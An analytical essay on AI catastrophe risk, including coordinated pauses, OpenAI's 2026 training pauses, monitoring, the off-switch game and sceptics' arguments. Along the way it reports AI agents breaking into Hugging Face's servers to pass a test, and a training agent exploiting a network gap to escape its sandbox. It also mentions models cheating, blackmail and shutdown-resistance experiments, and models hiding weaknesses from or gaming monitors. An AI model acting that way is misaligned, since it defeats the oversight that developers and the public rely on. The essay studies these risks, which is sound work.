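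Such extreme measures make sense only if control is almost certain to fail. Someone who thinks control has a fair chance of working might prefer to slow development and use the time to make AI safer. But competition makes it hard to slow down as well as to stop.

Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If one company stops alone, it bears all the losses from stopping, and everyone still faces a risk of 8 percent. The risk may not fall at all if the company's customers and engineers move to its rivals. All five companies might prefer to stop together, but none can make the others stop by stopping alone.

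In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work but not stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The leading companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier, a milder word than pausing. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement may be difficult.

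Countries are also competing to build AGI. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build it, and President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues object that at most one country could win such a race, that fear of losing could start a war, and that the winner might lose control of the AGI it built. They also see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If both governments believed that the winner would probably lose control, neither would want to race even if the other did, so the obstacle to a halt would be persuading them of the danger.

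### Checking that everyone complies

A treaty needs inspectors who can tell whether the parties are keeping it. Rendall and colleagues say AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Advanced chips are the easiest part to track, because only a few factories make them, but a limit on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to build capable models with less of it. Lawmakers have used 10²⁶ training operations as a threshold for the most advanced models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

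Inspectors also need to see things that developers want to keep secret. In October 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Two rival states would have even stronger reasons for secrecy. However, Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI itself could help monitor arms control agreements.

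### The costs of delay

A halt would also delay any benefits of AI. About 60 million people die each year, and more capable AI might prevent some of those deaths. If a year's delay lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 1 percent of the more than 8 billion people alive, or over 80 million lives. The delay would be worth it even if AI could have prevented every death that year.

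If the delay lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 8 million lives on average, and the decision would depend on how many deaths AI could prevent. This calculation leaves out future generations, which strengthen the case for delay. It also leaves out that less careful developers might take the lead, and then the delay might not lower the risk at all.

### OpenAI's pauses

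No international halt is in force, but OpenAI has paused some of its own work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

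The next pause followed another escape on 20 September. An agent in training, which was supposed to have no general internet access, found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of protection. This account is from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures.

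OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's December results.

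OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also wants developers to write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks, before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

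These episodes show that a leading company will accept delay and expense when its systems alarm its managers. But the pauses lasted only days or weeks, OpenAI decided when to end them, and its competitors did not have to pause too. Axios reports that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

### Common limits on the pace of development

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that several companies could adopt. The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next word is as hard as guessing among eight equally likely words. Developers would commit not to build models with a perplexity below a certain level until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

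Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing his company's loss figures. He agreed that developers need shared measures, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of the reply, companies that could not improve pretraining would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

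Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, add that a company could cheat. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some words in the test. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but might miss a subtler one.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about an *overhang*, a stock of improvements that companies have discovered but not yet used. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. Someone could also steal the unused methods. They still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people more time, and developers could improve a flawed standard later. They would prefer to limit progress in training methods too, with an outside body to judge compliance.

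In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies measure how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also planned to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations as the first to carry out such work inside OpenAI. These measures do not slow AI development, but a limit on it would be of little use if nobody could check that companies kept to it.

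### Bills before the US Congress

OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that companies' efforts alone are not enough. It calls for developers to act jointly and for governments to change developers' incentives and make monitoring easier. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill. Neither proposal had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

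By early December there were three more detailed proposals, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
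| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards, and officials can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest of the three to limiting the pace of development, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would let officials require meaningful human oversight of AI research, and so in effect ban research done entirely by AI. But apart from emergency powers to halt development, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow.

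Companies that call for regulation may still prefer weak rules. In October, a leak revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A US law would not by itself bind developers in China, so even the strongest of these bills would fall well short of the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

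### Aims that leave people in charge

The third route requires developers to give powerful AI systems aims that are safe for people, and to make sure those aims stay safe in new situations. The main objection is that developers cannot yet reliably choose or check a system's aims. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI agrees that it cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research.

One way to make mistakes less dangerous is to build a machine that is uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a machine that tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. The machine can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

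Suppose the action has a 0.8 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.2 chance of being worth −20. The machine does not know which, but the person does. The three choices are then worth, on average:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- letting the person decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The machine does best by letting the person decide, because the person will stop the action whenever it would do harm. It therefore has a reason to leave the off-switch alone, even without being ordered to. This is an exception to the argument that almost any aim gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off.

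The machine loses its incentive to ask a person before acting if it is certain what the action is worth. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and asking are both worth 10, so even a slight downside to waiting will make it go ahead. This is harmless if the machine is right, but if it is wrong, it would ignore the person in exactly the cases where the person should stop it.

Human error weakens the incentive too. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Letting the person decide is then worth

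0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. If the machine is 99 percent sure that the action is good, it will defer only to someone who is wrong less than about 2 percent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, for any pattern of machine beliefs and human error, the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

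The person may also be missing information. In the example, someone who knew no more than the machine would always let it go ahead, since the action is worth 4 on average, so the machine would gain nothing by asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to people who cannot observe everything. Missing information matters more as AI becomes more capable, because a machine that knows far more than its operators has less to learn from their decisions. The machine may also become more certain of what people want as it observes them.

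A more basic limitation of the model is its assumption that the machine's ultimate aim is to do what is best for the person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and a person's opinion of the attack would not have helped them do that. The off-switch game gives developers a good reason to build machines that are uncertain about human wishes, but it does not show how to make a machine care about those wishes.

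### Detecting and stopping dangerous systems

If some AI systems have dangerous aims, people could still survive by finding and stopping those systems in time. The escape on 20 September shows how this works. OpenAI's monitors detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours after that.

OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But in the September incident, most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. A month earlier, the company had said staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert. If the September alert was of that kind, staff took about five times as long.

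Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing being monitored. A company under pressure from rivals might be tempted to save that money, especially after a long period without incidents.

OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in its own defences, and they should find many that people would miss. But a model that wanted to escape later would have a reason not to report every weakness it found. Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence when a model can tell it is being tested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure, so people may not know which systems need the closest monitoring.

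Even very reliable monitoring may fail eventually. If the chance of a catastrophic failure is 1 percent every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the chance of ever having one stays below 2 percent. So monitoring does not have to be perfect from the start, but it has to keep improving faster than AI gets better at evading it. The same calculation applies to a ban, which would also have to hold year after year.

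### Whether control is impossible in principle

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues, in papers and in his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), that people cannot control a superintelligence even in principle. In one example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeyed literally would stop in the middle of the motorway. A more sensible car would pull over when it was safe. One that understood the passenger even better would guess that the passenger needed a toilet and drive to the nearest rest stop. A car that did what it thought best might drive to a gym, because it judged that the passenger needed exercise.

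As a self-driving car relies more on its own judgement, its passenger has less control over it. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both complete control over an AI and complete safety. He also argues that people could not predict everything a much more intelligent system would do without being as intelligent as it is. They also could not be sure they had checked it properly. Computer scientists have proved that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way, and any program used for checking might also contain errors.

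These points are weaker than they appear. Passengers give up some control to human taxi drivers and usually arrive safely. Someone who cannot predict a chess computer's moves can still predict that it will try to win, so people might be able to trust a system's aims without foreseeing its actions. Developers also do not need a method that works for every possible program. They could use only programs they can check, although this would rule out today's leading models, which nobody fully understands.

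The impossibility argument establishes that nobody can guarantee complete safety. But nobody can guarantee that an aircraft will not crash either, and flying is still very safe. Yampolskiy would reply that engineers learn from crashes, whereas a failure of superintelligence might be final, and that a system making billions of decisions will eventually make even very rare mistakes. If it makes a billion decisions a day and one in a billion is a mistake, it will make about one mistake a day. However, we cannot conclude that catastrophe is likely without knowing how many of those mistakes would be catastrophic, which the argument does not establish.

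An uncontrollable superintelligence might also treat people well, though a permanent loss of control would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Even if Yampolskiy is completely right, people could avoid the danger by not building superintelligence, or a technical limit could prevent them from building it. Suppose safe aims and monitoring are certain to fail, while a technical limit and a ban each have an independent 50 percent chance of failing. The chance that all four fail would then be 25 percent, compared with 6 percent before. Yampolskiy wants people to build only narrow AI tools for particular tasks, not superintelligence, so his argument is mainly a case for a ban.

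## Reasons given for dismissing the danger

Every proposal for preventing catastrophe requires giving up money, time or freedom, and people who think the danger is unreal see no reason to do so. They had to defend that view in public in September 2026, shortly after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026) quotes his warning of "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" if progress did not slow. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable. According to *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (董), a Chinese news report that draws on CNBC, the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump strongly opposed regulation.

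Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that AI might adopt subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody misuses it. LeCun, also known as a "godfather of AI", told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about extinction and that Anthropic's chief executive was "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

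People use "dismissal" for three attitudes. Some critics think the scenario is impossible, others think it is possible but too unlikely or too remote to act on, and others think that talking about it does harm, however likely it is. The machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan said in late September that superintelligence was a fine science-fiction topic but a very harmful one once it dominated public debate (Cerf 2026, in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Experts disagree in similar ways outside public debate. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert wrote that current methods do not lead to general AI at all, and another that the pressing risk was "evil corporations". A third thought the biggest risk was that people would rule catastrophe out.

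### Whether the scenario is science fiction

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that forecasts of superintelligence are speculation made to look like science. Intelligence has no precise definition, so nobody can say what a machine with far more of it would be like. It is also unknown whether a computer can reproduce human intelligence, though Bostrom treats this as obviously plausible. Grba sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would develop the idea of domination on its own and adopt it as its ultimate purpose. He adds that one can usually replace "superintelligence" in these stories with "deity" without losing anything.

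LeCun also calls an AI takeover science fiction, but for a different reason. He said in Seoul in October that AI improves gradually, in many separate fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

However, a takeover need not be sudden, and instrumental convergence requires only that power be useful for some other purpose. People can test whether a system can break into a server without defining intelligence. Grba himself finds it plausible that engineers could irreversibly hand critical tasks to powerful systems without adequate ways to control them, which is most of what the worried researchers fear.

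The likeness to fiction or religion is weak evidence either way. People wrote stories about travelling to the Moon long before anyone went, and a fear can attract zealots and still be well founded. As Grba points out, superintelligence would have no precedent to calibrate predictions against, which also makes it hard to be sure it will never come. Experts have been badly wrong about new technology before. Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

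Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the assumptions behind the forecasts. Of 233 entries found in two academic databases, they read the 81 peer-reviewed papers that were mainly about existential risk from AI. Many of the papers assumed that machines would become conscious as algorithms improved. Almost none discussed the chips, factories, money and politics on which AI depends. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

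This is a fair criticism of many of those papers. But a review like this can show only that people have argued badly for a conclusion, not that it is false. Bareis and colleagues accept that nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios, so they have no grounds for calling them impossible. They also ran their search in September 2024, before the blackmail and shutdown experiments and the attack on Hugging Face.

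### Whether it is too unlikely to act on

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers, made a more careful case in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*. They accept that a rogue superintelligence could cause human extinction but consider it extremely unlikely. One species wipes out another by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and they argue that AI is doing none of these to people. They add that AI will need people until machines can run the whole economy, which is a long way off because robots improve slowly. They see each large step towards such an economy as a checkpoint where people could stop.

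Richards and colleagues also object to an argument that resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that it is rational to believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every other problem. They suspect that most AI researchers do not accept this, since those researchers keep working in the field and do not want anyone to bomb data centres. An asteroid could also end humanity, yet governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable. Richards and colleagues support some research on extinction risks but do not want AI extinction to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

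The philosopher Huw Price has the best reply. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This holds even if the harm would not be infinite. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so much worse than an unnecessary examination. Price concludes that people who want to set the danger aside have a heavier burden of proof than people who want to look into it.

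One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that the cold could make the seals in its rockets fail, and their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about one in 100.

Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. To dismiss the danger from AI by that standard, a critic would have to be at least 99.99999 percent sure that it isn't real. Someone who thinks extinction "extremely unlikely" may be far less sure than that.

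Price's rule gives us a reason to investigate a danger, but not a way to decide how much to spend on it or whether a particular measure would help. It could also forbid almost anything if people applied it to every imaginable disaster. Price replies that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny, but his case then depends on estimates that may not be reliable. The comparison with asteroids has a similar weakness, because astronomers can work out the odds of a strike from craters and orbits, while nobody has a comparable record for AI.

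One of the examples Richards and colleagues give counts against their argument. To show that the more intelligent species does not always win, they describe how plants spread and changed the atmosphere in the Late Devonian period, which probably helped cause the loss of three quarters of all species. The plants did this without hostility, and Hawking thought AI might harm people in the same way.

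Their checkpoints are real, but people have to use them in time. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that the later ones would work, because a superintelligence could earn money, persuade people and acquire resources without permission. That leaves the checkpoints before anyone builds it. A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was an attempt to use one. So the argument from checkpoints supports careful monitoring and perhaps a pause, which people usually ask for because they take the danger seriously.

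Swoboda and colleagues also consider the view that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or gullible, so correcting those failings is enough. They argue that if every decision that leads to a disaster counts as a human failing, the view is true but useless. If only certain failings matter, finding out which ones requires studying how a catastrophe could happen. They add that leading experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one group must be fundamentally wrong.

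### Whether it distracts from present harms

Some critics argue that talk of extinction does harm, without denying that extinction is possible. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork, argues that debate about a future superintelligence draws attention away from present harms, such as an algorithm dictating an Amazon warehouse worker's movements. He thinks the debate also shapes policy. He説 points to a US executive order that placed its strictest requirements on very large models and future systems, and to a British taskforce on extreme risks, while laws on workplace surveillance remained inadequate. He also argues that money and prestige draw young researchers towards superintelligence. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, repeated the charge during the September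 dispute and said data centres and AI weapons were being neglected.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated different risks.

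In the first experiment, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was of borderline statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

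The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, and they did not test institutions. A person can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, but a legislature that spends a week on one bill cannot spend that week on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

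The limited evidence on policy does not fit well with the charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from current problems. Swoboda and colleagues note that the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Some measures against catastrophe do conflict with other goals, however. According to Richards and colleagues, a limit on publishing AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but could also protect monopolies and make models harder to inspect. People have to weigh such conflicts law by law. Even if talk of extinction did take too much attention, that would be a reason to divide attention better, not a reason to believe that the danger is unreal.

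### Who gains from the warnings

O'Sullivan's more serious charge is that the warnings serve the companies that make them. A company that says its product could end the world seems important enough to justify enormous investment. If it also says that only careful companies can be trusted to build the product, it can argue against outside control. LaBossiere adds that established companies may welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and new competitors cannot. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the scenario a story the industry has imposed.

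Ball's version doesn't fit the history, since Butler, Turing, Omohundro and Bostrom all raised the worry before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. O'Sullivan knows this history and grants that the early theorists clarified questions of control, which later helped with policy. He argues that companies found the idea useful, which is very likely true.

But a speaker's motive does not settle whether a claim is true. It affects only how much weight to give the speaker's word. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and then hears a company warn about it. If the company would have issued the warning in any case, because it attracts investors, the warning is worthless as evidence. The estimate should then stay at 10 percent, not fall. If the company would give the warning 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 30 percent of the time when it was not, the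 estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 percent.

People can check arguments and experiments without trusting whoever puts them forward. Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That affiliation is relevant, but it has no bearing on whether the governor's veto happened.

Both sides can also be suspected of self-interest. Tobacco and energy companies played down the risks of their products, and LeCun has his own AI company. Jordan says that young researchers who resign enjoy the attention and already have their stock options. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written at length on why experts disagree, finds such explanations too glib. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), he observes that many worried researchers have given up fortunes, and that the sceptics presumably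 want to survive too. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) sets a good example by defending Coxon against false stories about his career and politics, even though he rejects Coxon's forecast and thinks that constant talk of doom has made matters worse.

O'Sullivan could be right about the companies even if the danger is real. He recalls that OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman in 2023 but failed because Microsoft and most of the staff backed Altman. That episode is even more worrying if AI could escape human control.

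### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not dismiss the danger, though they are often listed as sceptics. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control. But they reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, a concept they find incoherent as usually described.

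Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI's large effects are likely to take decades. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to adopt those products and change how they work. Each of these stages has its own speed limit. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They present this as the middle of the range of outcomes they expect, not as a certainty, and they do not try to say what comes afterwards.

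In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which criticises two camps. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They find this view among both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other camp wants to protect existing professions and rules from change. Kapoor and colleagues think that AI is transformative but that institutions will set the pace of change. For example, even if AI discovers drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years, so they want to ask how to speed up trials safely.

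Kapoor and Narayanan treat alignment as one of several defences and think the most neglected is *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which they also wrote, gives the examples of paying people to report security flaws, helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The alternative is to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. Kapoor and Narayanan call this brittle, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones and a single breakthrough that makes training cheap could defeat it.

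They also explain why resilience is neglected. It requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, which the US government is bad at organising. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler, and it feels fair because the burden falls on those who create the risk.

### If AI can remove the bottlenecks

Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, two for research and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes the research 100 times faster, the process still takes just over eight years, because trials and approval are the bottleneck. But if AI also cuts trials and approval to one year, perhaps by simulating patients, the process takes about one year in total. Bottlenecks therefore slow change only until they are removed, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to remove some of them for the benefits this would bring.

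People may also remove other obstacles under competitive pressure. A company that waits for human approval could lose to one that does not, as in the argument about gradual disempowerment. If AI learned to do AI research by itself, it could try to overcome any obstacles that remained.

Kapoor and colleagues take that last possibility seriously and plan to test for it repeatedly. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. This claim is useful because later results could prove it wrong. If agents begin to produce good open-ended research, the case for a slow transition will be much weaker.

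Slow adoption offers even less protection against an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They mean human attackers, but the same is true of an AI system that acts against people. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers within days, and Hugging Face did not have to adopt them first. So although the speed limits give good reason to expect slow effects on jobs, they are weak evidence that a loss of control would be slow.

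Resilience would still help, since secure software makes a hospital harder to attack whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI. It helps less against an AI that finds weaknesses faster than people can repair them, and not at all after a loss from which nobody can recover.

### The power that AI confers

Nielsen thinks the debate about rogue AI has misled both sides. Many people doubt that machines could escape human control, so they dismiss existential risk altogether. In his view, the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whoever uses it, so even a perfectly obedient system could help someone destroy the world.

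Nielsen builds on Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, the idea that there may be a cheap, easily made technology that could end civilisation. He calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one, but candidates include engineered diseases and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Some people would use such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, and police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. It failed largely because it lacked competence, which superintelligence could supply.

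Developers can train a system to refuse such requests, but Nielsen expects others to remove the refusals or build systems without them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made one freely available model much more helpful for work on dangerous viruses. Nielsen suspects that alignment research has made catastrophe more likely, because it makes AI more attractive to customers and so speeds up development. The method that made ChatGPT polite, for example, helped start the race to build more powerful systems.

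One reason given is that society has always adapted to dangerous inventions. Nielsen imagines telling people in 5000 BCE that each of their descendants would have a thousand times their destructive power. They would have expected ruin, but laws and institutions improved. He accepts that this could happen again, but sees no guarantee that institutions will improve as quickly as AI does.

Nielsen's argument is strong against anyone who rejects existential risk only because machines will have no aims of their own. It is weaker as an argument against alignment research, since a world with dangerous technology would be no safer if its AI systems were also out of control. It also depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists and whether defence can keep up, and nobody knows the answer to either question. Nielsen prefers work that strengthens institutions and defences outside the AI companies. This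 is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan mean by resilience, though he is far more afraid than they are.

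## What probability estimates of AI catastrophe are worth

How much is worth giving up to prevent an AI catastrophe seems to depend on how likely one is. Researchers often express that likelihood as a single percentage, called *p(doom)*. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10 percent and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

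Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are hard to compare. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, as saying there is a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, a phrase that could stand for almost any number. According to Axios, people inside an AI company can use 10 percent to mean that they are enormously uncertain about an unprecedented technology.

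### The tournament of 2022

The most elaborate attempt to get better estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They argued with one another, and the organisers paid them for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

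The median AI expert ended up with a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster ended up with 0.38 percent. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. Few participants changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

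The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction from AI was 2 percent. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. Wording may sway experts less than the public, but they too were guessing about something nobody has observed.

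### What the first results revealed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

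Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

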